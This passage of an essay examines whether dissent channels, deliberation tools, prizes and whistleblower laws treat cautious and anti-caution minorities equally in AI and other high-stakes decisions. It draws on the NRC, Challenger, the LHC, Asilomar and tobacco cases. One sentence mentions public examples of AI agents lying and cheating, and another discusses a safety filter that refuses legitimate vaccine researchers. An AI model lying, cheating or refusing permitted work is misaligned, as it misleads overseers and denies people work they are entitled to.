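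The adversarial collaboration comes closest of these studies to comparing caution about AI with its opposite. It had equal numbers on each side and required them to answer each other. But neither side was a minority, the two sides differed in expertise and time spent, and they had no decision to make.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared matched cautious and anti-caution minorities in decisions about AI. Researchers could give groups of five a file of test results on a fictional AI model and ask them whether to release or withhold the model. In half of the groups, four members would receive evidence that favors release and the fifth would receive evidence of a danger. In the other half, the roles would be reversed. People outside the experiment would first rate how persuasive the arguments are, so that dissenters on both sides had equally persuasive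 material.

The dissenter should be right in half of the cases in each direction, so that the researchers can tell whether groups change their minds for better or worse. Some groups would use a dissent-preserving tool, and others would discuss the cases without one. The researchers could then compare, between the kinds of dissenter, how often the tool led groups to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a good decision.

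They would also have to separate the direction of the dissent from the stakes and the burden of proof, given what happened in the mock juries. In one version, participants would lose the same amount of money for wrongly releasing the model as for wrongly withholding it, and the group would have to choose without a default. Later versions could make the loss for wrongful release ten times as large, or make withholding the default, to measure how much of any advantage for the cautious dissenter came from each change.

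The experiment would need thousands of people. Suppose cautious dissenters change the group's decision 30% of the time and anti-caution dissenters 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 290 groups of each kind, or 2,900 people in total, for a single tool. Adding groups without the tool would at least double that. The study would then be about as large as the Habermas Machine study, which shows that a well-funded team could run it.

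## Dissent channels and tools in use

Nobody has run that experiment, but organizations have operated dissent channels for decades, and a few have published records of how people used them. The written rules usually show whether a channel is open to both sides. It is much harder to find out whether a channel changes decisions equally often in both directions, because hardly anyone has sorted past dissents into requests for more caution and requests for less.

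### Polis

Participants in a Polis conversation write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They can reply to a statement only by writing another. The software arranges the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to place people who vote alike close together on a map. Finally, it divides the participants into groups, usually between two and five, and displays the statements that most distinguish each group from the others.

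Polis also ranks statements by "group-informed consensus". It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. Suppose a conversation about AI has one group of 900 people and another of 100. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, it has the support of 82% of all participants but scores only 0.09. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with scores 0.49. Whichever group wants more caution, the small group can keep a statement it dislikes off the consensus list, but a statement that only the small group supports will also score low.

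The method does little for one person with an unusual view, whether that person is worried about AI risk or skeptical of it. The software assigns them to whichever group votes most like them, and their view remains only as one statement among hundreds.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which principles an AI model should follow. The participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the software found two groups among them. The groups disagreed about a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The organizers therefore left both statements out of the final list of principles, so the list doesn't show this disagreement.

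Weinberg proposes independent tests of whether AI summaries preserve dissenting and uncommon contributions as well as human summaries do, and would bar from public deliberation any tool that fails. Such a test would need to measure each side of the AI risk debate separately. If human summarizers kept 70% of uncommon views on each side, a tool that kept 90% of the views favoring caution and 50% of those opposing it could match the human average and pass.

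### Community Notes

On the social network X, volunteers write notes to add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The published algorithm models each rating like this:

rating = m + g + h + (r × n)

Here m is the average rating, g is the rater's generosity, and h is the note's helpfulness to raters in general. The software uses past ratings to learn a scale that captures what divides the raters, and r and n are the rater's and the note's positions on that scale. A note normally needs an h of at least 0.40 to appear.

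Suppose m is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and half of them are at +1 on the scale and half at −1. If everyone on one side rates a note helpful (1) and everyone on the other rates it unhelpful (0), h is 0 and the note stays hidden. If all of one side and 80% of the other find it helpful, h is 0.40 and the note appears. The real calculation also pulls estimates toward zero, so a note needs somewhat more support than this. Swapping the two sides gives the same results, so the rule is neutral between them.

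A note that only one side supports remains visible to volunteers and in the data that X publishes, but ordinary readers never see it. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the notes written by March 2025 never reached the public. Thomas Renault and colleagues reported in 2025 that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, which could be because Republicans posted more misleading material.

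The scale mostly reflects party politics, and opinion on AI doesn't follow party lines closely, so a note can win support from political opponents without winning support from both sides of the AI debate. Two raters who "usually disagree" may be a Democrat and a Republican who both think AI is moving too fast, as most Americans do. If the volunteers resemble the public, worried people in both parties could give enough support to a note describing a post as complacent about AI, while a note describing a post as alarmist would have fewer potential supporters.

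### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of State Department employees signed a letter protesting the invasion of Cambodia. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) recounts that a senior official received a middle-of-the-night demand to fire them all. They kept their jobs, and in February 1971 the department allowed officers to submit dissenting statements "without fear of pressure or penalty". It created the formal Dissent Channel in April 1972.

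The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* explains that US citizens working for the department could use the channel to challenge any substantive policy and receive a high-level review and response. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* excluded complaints about management or personnel, but it didn't limit the direction of a dissent. Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) describes a message from an officer in Geneva who thought a policy of opposing all new United Nations spending was too rigid.

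Of the best-known dissent messages, only one from the embassy in Kabul clearly favored caution. In 2016, 51 officials urged military strikes against the Syrian government, which the White House considered too risky. In January 2017, about 1,000 employees objected to President Trump's travel ban, which he justified on security grounds. In July 2021, 23 employees at the Kabul embassy warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and asked for evacuation flights to begin by August 1.

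The Kabul message also shows how hard it is to tell whether a dissent had any effect. The day after the employees sent it, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had helped the United States, but officials had already been planning those flights. Someone who knew only the two dates could easily credit the dissenters with a decision that others had already made.

The department received more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, or about eight a year. It keeps the messages and their authors' names confidential, which protects employees but leaves outsiders to judge the channel mainly by leaks. Leaked messages tend to be dramatic ones with many signatures, so they probably aren't typical.

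A right to a reply doesn't entitle a dissenter to a change in policy. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the chairperson of an employee forum objected in the early 1970s that the procedures didn't require the State Department to act on a dissent. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* reviewed channels at six agencies and found few public cases in which a dissent led to change. Many employees told the group that the channels were a waste of time. How dissent is received also depends on who is in charge. In Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent* (2023), union officials praised the department's leaders at the time for engaging with dissenters.

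### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has left a much better record. Its employees can object to a draft through a "non-concurrence" process, or to an established position by filing a differing professional opinion. Under the rules in NRC (2023), any staff member or contractor with "a differing view about an established technical, legal, or policy issue" can use the second process. A panel reviews the objection. It usually has three members, and one is someone the filer proposed. A senior manager then decides, and the filer can appeal.

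Filers have used the process to oppose excessive caution and won. The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2010-001* concerns a nuclear fuel company that wanted to estimate the uranium left in a few cylinders instead of measuring it. Technical staff approved the request and concluded that it needed no environmental assessment because it couldn't affect the environment. The agency's lawyers disagreed. Four employees filed in October 2010, arguing that the assessment would waste money and that such spending "hinders the protection of public health and safety" by taking resources from more serious problems.

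The panel sided with the employees the following April. In May the general counsel, whose office had taken the opposite position, called it "a close case" and accepted the panel's conclusion. But the panel also said that better communication would probably have spared the agency from preparing an assessment. The decision apparently came too late to save that work, and it mattered mostly for later requests.

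Other filers wanted more caution. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The license allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62. NRC staff formally opposed the agency's approval. In a 2009 case that the NRC released, an adviser objected when managers decided not to enforce part of a fire-protection rule.

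Some dissents are hard to classify. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule* includes objections from one employee who thought the rule was too strict in making companies do an unnecessary analysis of the consequences of an attack, and too lax in letting them rely on human actions instead of protection built into the plant. The NRC's *DPO Case File for DPO-2017-005* contains a dissent about recordkeeping in a regional office.

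These cases show that the channel works in both directions, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often each side uses it or wins. The agency doesn't appear to publish a count by direction. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* gives only yearly totals, which add up to 23 differing professional opinions from 2014 to 2018. The number rose from one in 2015 to 11 in 2017, perhaps partly because of the argument over Palo Verde.

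A researcher could read the public case files and record what each filer wanted, but would miss the files that filers chose not to release.

### Silence and influence

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) rejects the number of filings as a measure of effectiveness because more filings could mean either that people trust the process or that managers are making worse decisions. He also notes that the agency makes thousands of decisions a year, and that the number of disagreements its staff settle informally "is not measurable".

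The records also leave out people who disagreed and kept quiet. In a staff survey that NRC (2014) describes, 15% of employees were unwilling to file a differing professional opinion. On another question, 18% worried that filing could affect their career development, and 46% weren't sure. Some of these employees may have had no dissent to file, so the figures don't measure how many dissents were lost. The published results also don't show whether people who wanted looser rules were more or less afraid to file than people who wanted stricter ones, so they can't establish whether the channel is neutral in effect.

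All nine filers who answered a separate survey said that managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the agency had surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there, so the results exclude anyone who had quit in frustration or felt pushed out.

The evidence of retaliation may come from a very small sample. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* reports that 100% of the responses for 2016 described negative consequences from filing, but notes that they could all have come from a single worker.

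Fitzgerald, Boger and colleagues (2002) read all 47 case files from about the previous eight years for their *Review of the NRC's Differing Professional Views and Opinions Program*. They recommended special awards for two filers whose objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". The number of successful objections may be higher, because the reviewers were looking for people who deserved more recognition and had set aside others who had already received it.

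The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the NRC would keep its dissent process even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it gives staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, Lutz and Cole (2025) report that, according to former officials, some filers only want their view on record and aren't trying to overturn a decision.

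### Ranking dissent by danger

The NRC changed its procedure for differing views in March 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that a new screening tool ranks objections by safety significance, and that the agency devotes more resources to the higher-ranked ones. The agency also cut its target time for a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Congress had asked it to keep a dissent's effect on schedules proportionate to the safety issue.

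Saving time on trivial disputes is sensible, but the ranking may not treat both sides equally. An employee who warns that a generator could fail is claiming that the issue matters a lot for safety, while one who thinks an assessment is pointless is claiming that it hardly matters for safety at all. The second employee's objection could therefore rank low because it is correct. The filers in the 2010 case might have received less attention under this system, although a faster answer would have helped them more than a long investigation.

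The shorter deadlines could disadvantage cautious filers. Their objections may require new calculations about how a reactor would behave in an accident, and even 21 business days is not long for that. In two pilot cases, the agency reviewed non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are weak evidence of how it would handle a difficult one.

An AI company could avoid part of the problem if it ranked objections by how serious the possible mistake is, whether that mistake is too much caution or too little. A claim that a useless safeguard is delaying medical research would then rank high if the delay could lead to many deaths, even though the safeguard itself poses no danger.

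### How AI science panels record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, draws on about 100 experts and records most disagreement in its main text. According to the January 2025 edition, some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. This wording includes both sides but doesn't show how many experts hold each view or who they are.

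The interim version from May 2024 also carried a short statement of disagreement, similar to a minority report, from a senior adviser. The adviser objected that the report's language made humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did.

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI works under a 2025 General Assembly resolution that calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. The resolution apparently contains no procedure for minority reports. Members can describe uncertainty in the text or disagree in public, as some did in September 2026, but a member who loses an argument over the wording has no guaranteed place to explain their objection.

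Neither panel recommends particular policies, which makes agreement easier but leaves out much of the AI debate. Because the reports propose no laws, someone who accepts the danger but thinks a licensing law would be useless can't record that objection in them, and someone who wants a pause can't object that a proposed law is too weak.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Funders who worry about AI have also paid people to disagree with them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its thinking about AI. It published its own estimates so that entrants knew what they had to change. One was a 15% chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070.

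An entry that moved this estimate from 15% to below 7% or above 35% could win $500,000. The top prize was for moving it below 3% or above 75%. Either side could win, but the thresholds were not equally far from 15%. Going from 15% to 3% divides the odds of catastrophe by about 6, while going from 15% to 75% multiplies them by 17. If moving the odds by the same factor takes about equally strong evidence in either direction, the top prize was easier to win for someone who thought the fund was too worried.

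FTX collapsed that November, before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. The contest ended before anyone could learn whether a $1.5 million prize would produce a persuasive argument.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, ran a smaller contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. It asked for essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 and on the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Its own employees judged the entries and looked for essays that informed their thinking, whether by changing their estimates, clarifying a concept or identifying an important consideration.

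At least five of the six winning essays gave reasons to think transformative AI would be less dangerous or arrive later. Two entries won first prizes of $50,000 each. In one, Basil Halperin and two co-authors argued that interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI soon. In the other, Quintin Pope rejected an argument from human evolution that AI abilities would suddenly advance faster than alignment. Another winner, Michael Cohen, argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

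The choice of winners shows that Open Philanthropy, a cautious funder, was willing to reward people who disagreed with it, but not that it changed its mind. It didn't publish the judges' estimates from before and after they read the essays. It went on to spend heavily on AI safety, but that spending is compatible with a real change of view, since a judge whose estimate of the risk fell from 15% to 8% would still have good reason to fund the work.

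In a contest, the people whose views are being challenged also choose the judges, whereas the NRC lets the person filing a dissent propose a panel member. A funder could improve on both contests by asking judges to record their estimates before they read the entries, and by publishing how much those estimates changed, even if the change was zero. No AI company or investor on the anti-caution side appears to have offered a similar prize for arguments that AI is more dangerous than they think.

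### Laws that protect reports of danger

Whistleblower laws for AI employees mostly protect dissent in favor of caution. Suppose an employee objects to a filter that stops a model from answering certain questions about viruses. She thinks attackers can evade it by rewording their questions, while vaccine researchers keep getting refusals. The table shows what she could claim under three sets of rules.

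| Rules | What they protect | What she could claim | What she could not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or of violations of the state's rules for AI developers | The filter doesn't work, so a catastrophic danger remains, or the company is misleading the public about it | The danger is imaginary and the filter only obstructs research |
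| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Reports of breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company breaks data-protection law when it runs the filter | The filter is legal but useless, or the law that requires it is a mistake |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Reports of violations of federal law, of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or of failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI | The company knows that attackers can evade the filter and is ignoring the danger | The company is withholding useful answers for no good reason |

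The employee's protection therefore depends on why she thinks the filter is pointless. She can report that the danger remains if she believes in it but doubts the remedy, whereas she has nothing to report if she thinks there was never any danger. SB 53 also covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a colleague who deals with the frustrated vaccine researchers may have no protection.

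SB 53 does allow one kind of report that would support the anti-caution side. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could include exaggerating the risk. A covered employee with good evidence that her company had invented a danger, perhaps to encourage rules that would hurt competitors, could report it. But the law excuses statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest overestimate would rarely count as a violation.

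The EU rules are formally more even-handed, because they protect reports of illegal conduct whether the company was too careless or too strict. In practice they are still likely to favor caution, because the AI Act contains many duties to test, document and monitor AI systems but no general duty to release a useful one.

### Stop-work authority

Some industries let workers stop dangerous work as well as report it. Since 2013, US rules for offshore oil and gas have required companies to let all personnel stop work, without fear of reprisal, when they see an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. A worker who thinks a stoppage is unnecessary can't order work to resume. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can do that, after determining that the danger has passed or never existed.

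The arrangement gives everyone a temporary veto. A needless stoppage ends as soon as the person in charge is satisfied, so the arrangement avoids most of the losses that a permanent veto would cause in a large group. Such a stoppage can still do harm if stopping is itself dangerous or if the person in charge is afraid to restart.

People with written authority to stop work may also not use it. Investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 people, listed the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings as a contributing cause. A count of stoppages would have missed this failure because it includes only the times when work stopped.

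### Should the protection be one-way?

The best argument for protecting only reports of danger is that companies most want to suppress them. Secrecy also does more harm here, because people outside the company could be hurt by a danger they had no way to discover.

Protecting both sides would also have drawbacks. A whistleblower law overrides some of an employer's right to keep secrets. Almost any unreleased product might benefit somebody, so a law that protected everyone who thought a company was too slow would let employees disclose plans and technical details whenever they were overruled on a launch date.

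An employee who publicly called a safeguard useless could embarrass leaders who support pacing AI development as much as a warning about risk would embarrass a company eager to sell. Even where leaders are neutral, a safety team may resent a colleague who says its work accomplishes nothing.

Protecting only employees who warn of danger can also mislead whoever receives the reports. Suppose 20 employees know of a serious danger and another 20 know of a harmful and needless restriction. If half of the protected group speaks up but only a tenth of the unprotected group does, a regulator hears ten warnings of danger and two complaints about overcaution. The regulator might conclude that recklessness is five times as common as overcaution, although the two are equally common.

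The NRC avoids much of this conflict by separating two kinds of protection. Its internal process accepts dissent in either direction and forbids reprisals against anyone who uses it. Employees also have the right to take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress. An AI company could do the same without a new law. The employee who thinks the virus filter is useless could then make her case internally without risking her job, even if she had no right to publish the company's secrets.

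## Cases from other fields in which minorities urged more or less caution

The nuclear regulator's case files show what dissenters wanted but seldom show who was right. Later events or research made that clearer in a few famous disputes outside AI. The table groups five of these disputes by what the minority wanted and how well its claim held up.

| | Minority wanted more caution | Minority wanted less caution |
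|---|---|---|
| Claim held up or gained ground | Engineers before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Critics of the first rules on gene splicing, 1975 |
| Claim did not hold up | Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, 2008–2010 | Tobacco companies, from 1953, and the US Energy Department's climate working group, 2025 |

A sixth case, the Team B exercise of 1976, can't be classed as urging either more caution or less. Its members wanted the United States to be more afraid of the Soviet Union, which was an argument for more weapons.

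Six cases can't show which kind of dissenter is usually right, partly because people mostly remember disputes that ended dramatically. Suppose engineers object to 100 launches, managers go ahead every time, and two of the vehicles explode. Everyone will hear about those two and almost nobody about the other 98, so engineers who object will seem to be nearly always right. Some of the other 98 objections may have been sound too, since a launch with a 10% risk of exploding usually succeeds. Needless restrictions are even easier to forget, because they don't cause a visible disaster.

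Hindsight also makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. The cases are better evidence of how a dissent got lost or spread further than it deserved.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that it might be about 26°F at launch the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. They recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. After that 53°F flight, they had found jet-black grease between two seals, a sign that gas had got past the first one.

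Their evidence was suggestive but thin. NASA officials on the conference call noted that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, though the engineer Roger Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked. One NASA official, George Hardy, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Another, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

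Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

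Normally, a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly. That evening, as Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The reversal mattered because nobody had flight data from below 53°F. Thiokol could not prove that the rocket was unsafe without that data, though its absence would have been a good reason to wait if the company had been asked to prove that the rocket was safe.

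Even the accident wouldn't have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. If each of six seals independently has a one-in-six chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 67%, but nobody can prove beforehand that any particular seal will leak. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, makes the same complaint in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, saying "It's impossible to prove that it's unsafe." He and his colleagues had said that the cold significantly increased the risk, which is a claim about probability.

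About ten engineers took part in the private discussion with the four managers, and Boisjoly testified that no engineer ever spoke in favor of launching. The engineers were powerless even though they outnumbered the managers, so a tool that gave extra protection to small clusters of opinion might have protected the managers.

Sending the engineers' objection up the chain of command would have been more useful. The two most senior officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard about it. Mulloy called Aldrich late that night to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his level of management had settled the matter. Thiokol's fax recommending launch gave only the company's final position, but it could have included a page with the engineers' continuing objections.

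The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, who directed the NASA center in charge of the boosters, testified that he would have objected had he known how many engineers were opposed, but it would have been hard for him to say anything else after seven deaths. Hardy's statement before the launch is better evidence, because he said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice even though he was appalled by it.

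### A lawsuit to stop the collider

The opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at nearly the speed of light, easily got attention. In 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a science writer, sued in a federal court in Hawaii to keep it from operating. They feared it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports their argument that CERN, the European laboratory that runs the machine, had failed to show this wouldn't happen. They were asking CERN to prove safety about as completely as NASA had asked Thiokol to prove danger.

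That summer, a panel of physicists appointed by CERN gave a good answer. Particles from space have been hitting one another, and the Earth, at very high energies for billions of years. The panel concluded that the collider would produce nothing that these natural collisions had not already produced.

The courts never had to judge the physics in detail. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (2008) for lack of jurisdiction. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), an appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case couldn't proceed, because Wagner had shown no "credible threat of harm" and the US government didn't control the collider. The collider was already running at half power by then, according to *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010).

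The dispute also shows that cautious dissenters can misuse other people's words. Several physicists, two of them Nobel Prize winners, had made a submission to the first court. They believed that the opponents had misread it in a way that implied support for the lawsuit, so the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief on their behalf in the appeal. A right to challenge misleading summaries, like the one Zaghouani proposes for online deliberation, would have helped the majority here.

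If 1,000 physicists had used the arithmetic mean to pool their estimates of the risk that the collider would kill everyone, and 999 had said zero while one said 1%, the pooled risk would have been 0.001%. With nearly seven billion people alive, that is almost 70,000 expected deaths, enough to keep the collider closed forever. The group would have done better to ask the dissenter why they thought the argument from natural collisions was wrong.

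The Earth's survival is weaker evidence against Wagner and Sancho than it looks. If the risk had been one in a thousand, which is unacceptably high, the Earth would still have survived 999 times out of 1,000. And if a minority had ever been right that an experiment would destroy the world, nobody would be alive to record it. Every past prediction of human extinction will therefore look wrong to us, so a long list of them is little evidence about the next one. The argument from natural collisions doesn't have this weakness, because it also relies on the survival of other objects in space.

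### The gene-splicing rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a small group of American molecular biologists called for a moratorium on such experiments. The following February, 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the California conference center where the AI panel would meet in 2009, and replaced the moratorium with complicated safety rules.

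According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), only two people at Asilomar, the Nobel Prize-winning biologists James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, warned against regulating risks that nobody could quantify in advance. They thought such regulation might bring the police into the laboratory. Watson had signed the call for a moratorium the year before but had since changed sides.

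In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles. Critics of the rules then gained allies among the scientists behind Asilomar. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped lead the discussions before the conference, was worried that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. In 1980 and 1981 some of the conference's organizers supported proposals to make them voluntary. The NIH rejected that idea but relaxed the guidelines rapidly, and by about 1982 it had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

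Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the Asilomar rules made it harder to find out how large the risks were, because they severely limited experiments. The critics therefore had trouble getting the evidence they needed.

The rules were later relaxed, but that doesn't show that Watson and Lederberg were right in 1975. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, argues in the memoir's foreword that nobody then had a firm basis for estimating the danger. He thinks the rules delayed research by two or three years at most, and that the delay was arguably prudent. Patients waiting for medicines made with the new techniques might have disagreed.

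The safety record gradually became better evidence for the critics. Harmless experiments in sealed laboratories gave little evidence about what would happen without the seals. But biologists worked under much looser rules from the early 1980s, and the accidents people had feared still didn't happen.

Walters mostly blames the delays of 1976 to 1978 on a problem that was easier to fix, the lack of a clear process for revising the guidelines. Without one, a proposal to change a rule could look like an attempt to break it. Annual reviews would have given both the critics and people who thought the rules too weak a regular chance to present new evidence.

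Asilomar's fame also affects what people learn from it. The Center for Genetics and Society carries an article describing the conference as "near-mythic", a model of scientists taking responsibility for governing themselves. People who celebrate it for that reason are likely to remember the organizers better than the two men who objected.

### How genuine results can mislead

Tobacco companies also opposed precautions, but with much less excuse. In 1953, after a study showed that cigarette tar caused cancer in mice, the heads of six American companies hired a public relations firm. The next year they set up a research committee, which sent a pamphlet questioning the link between smoking and cancer to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies' own research had already connected smoking with health risks.

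Much of the research that the committee promoted was sound. For example, the committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was useful to the tobacco companies because it offered another possible explanation for a smoker's lung cancer.

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model of this strategy. Scientists compare two actions. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, perhaps 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is better or worse than A. In each round, the scientists who favor B test it a fixed number of times, and they update their beliefs from their own results and their neighbors'. Policymakers start out skeptical of B, run no tests, and learn from some of the scientists.

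A "propagandist" who wants the policymakers to prefer A also watches all the scientists and passes on every genuine result in which B did badly, and nothing else. In many of the simulations, the scientists correctly concluded that B was better while the policymakers became nearly certain that it was worse.

In a simplified version, 20 scientists each test B ten times, and a policymaker knows that B's success rate is either 55% or 45%. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same factor, so the policymaker only needs to know the number of successes minus the number of failures.

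- An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, for a score of +1. All 20 studies together score +20.
- By chance, about 26% of the studies have more failures than successes. These five or so studies together score about −16.
- A policymaker who hears from five scientists and the propagandist gets +5 and −16. If they began with a 25% belief that B is better, it falls to about 4% after one round.
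- A policymaker who hears from all 20 scientists gets +20 and −16, so the belief rises from 25% to about 43%.

The second policymaker hears the bad results twice, once from the scientists and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues included this double counting because repetition makes evidence more persuasive. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the general pattern stayed the same.

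Larger studies are the best defense against the propagandist. With 100 tests per study, about 13% of studies point the wrong way. With 1,000 tests, fewer than one in a thousand do, which leaves the propagandist with almost nothing to share. Adding scientists can make things worse if policymakers still listen to the same number of them, because the extra scientists also produce more misleading results for the propagandist to share.

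In another version, the propagandist pays for new studies and publishes only the convenient ones. The best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. Someone who can afford 1,000 tests of B could run each as a separate study and publish only the 450 or so failures, whereas a single large study would almost certainly show that B is better. But sharing other people's results is often more effective, cheaper and harder to detect.

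The model shows that the strategy can work, but it doesn't measure how much the strategy delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence for that. The policymakers in the model are also rather trusting, since they never question why someone keeps sending them the same kind of result.

### Neutral rules and unequal money

Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each theory in every round. This never made the policymakers' beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and it often made them much less accurate. I calculate that, with ten tests per study, two random results move a policymaker toward the truth almost four times as fast, on average, as one result from each side. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give controversial subjects balanced coverage,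 and the tobacco industry used that rule to get its research on the air.

A tool that gives a majority and a minority equal space for evidence could have the same effect. It would disadvantage whichever side the full evidence supports, so the rule favors neither caution nor its opponents.

Money can make the effect more lopsided. Suppose a tool accepts any genuine study from anyone and displays them all alike. Researchers have run 100 small studies of a new AI safeguard that is slightly better than the old one, with the same success rates as B and A. About 50 favor the new safeguard, 26 count against it and the rest are ties. A company that dislikes the safeguard pays staff to find and submit all 26, while a volunteer who supports it has time to submit only ten. The tool displays all 36 studies, as its rule requires, but a reader who trusts the display will wrongly conclude that the new safeguard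 is worse.

The cautious side could select evidence in the same way. The theories in the model are labeled only A and B, so its results don't depend on which one calls for a precaution. If the new safeguard were slightly worse than the old one, a well-funded campaign for AI safety could collect the 26 studies in which it happened to do better. The thousands of public examples of AI agents lying and cheating that Cotra mentions are also genuine, but without knowing how many runs produced them, nobody can tell whether agents cheat in 1% of tasks or 30%.

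Selective sharing can exaggerate how often something happens when the cautious side does it, or hide that it happens at all when their opponents do. A panel deciding whether a risk is high enough to act on needs to avoid both mistakes.

In practice, the side with more to spend gains more. AI developers generally have much more money than the nonprofits that worry about them, although some developers now support pacing as well. A tool could limit this advantage by requiring anyone who submits a result to include every other result from the same series of tests and name whoever paid for them. Displaying combined totals would also help, because it would no longer matter who had submitted more studies. In the safeguard example, the total would be about 550 successes in 1,000 tests. Both rules would apply regardless of which side a result supports.

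### A dissenting panel chosen by the government

In 2025 the US government backed a minority view in climate science. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* describes the five as known for their skepticism of climate science and says their task was to provide a "balanced" view that challenged the consensus.

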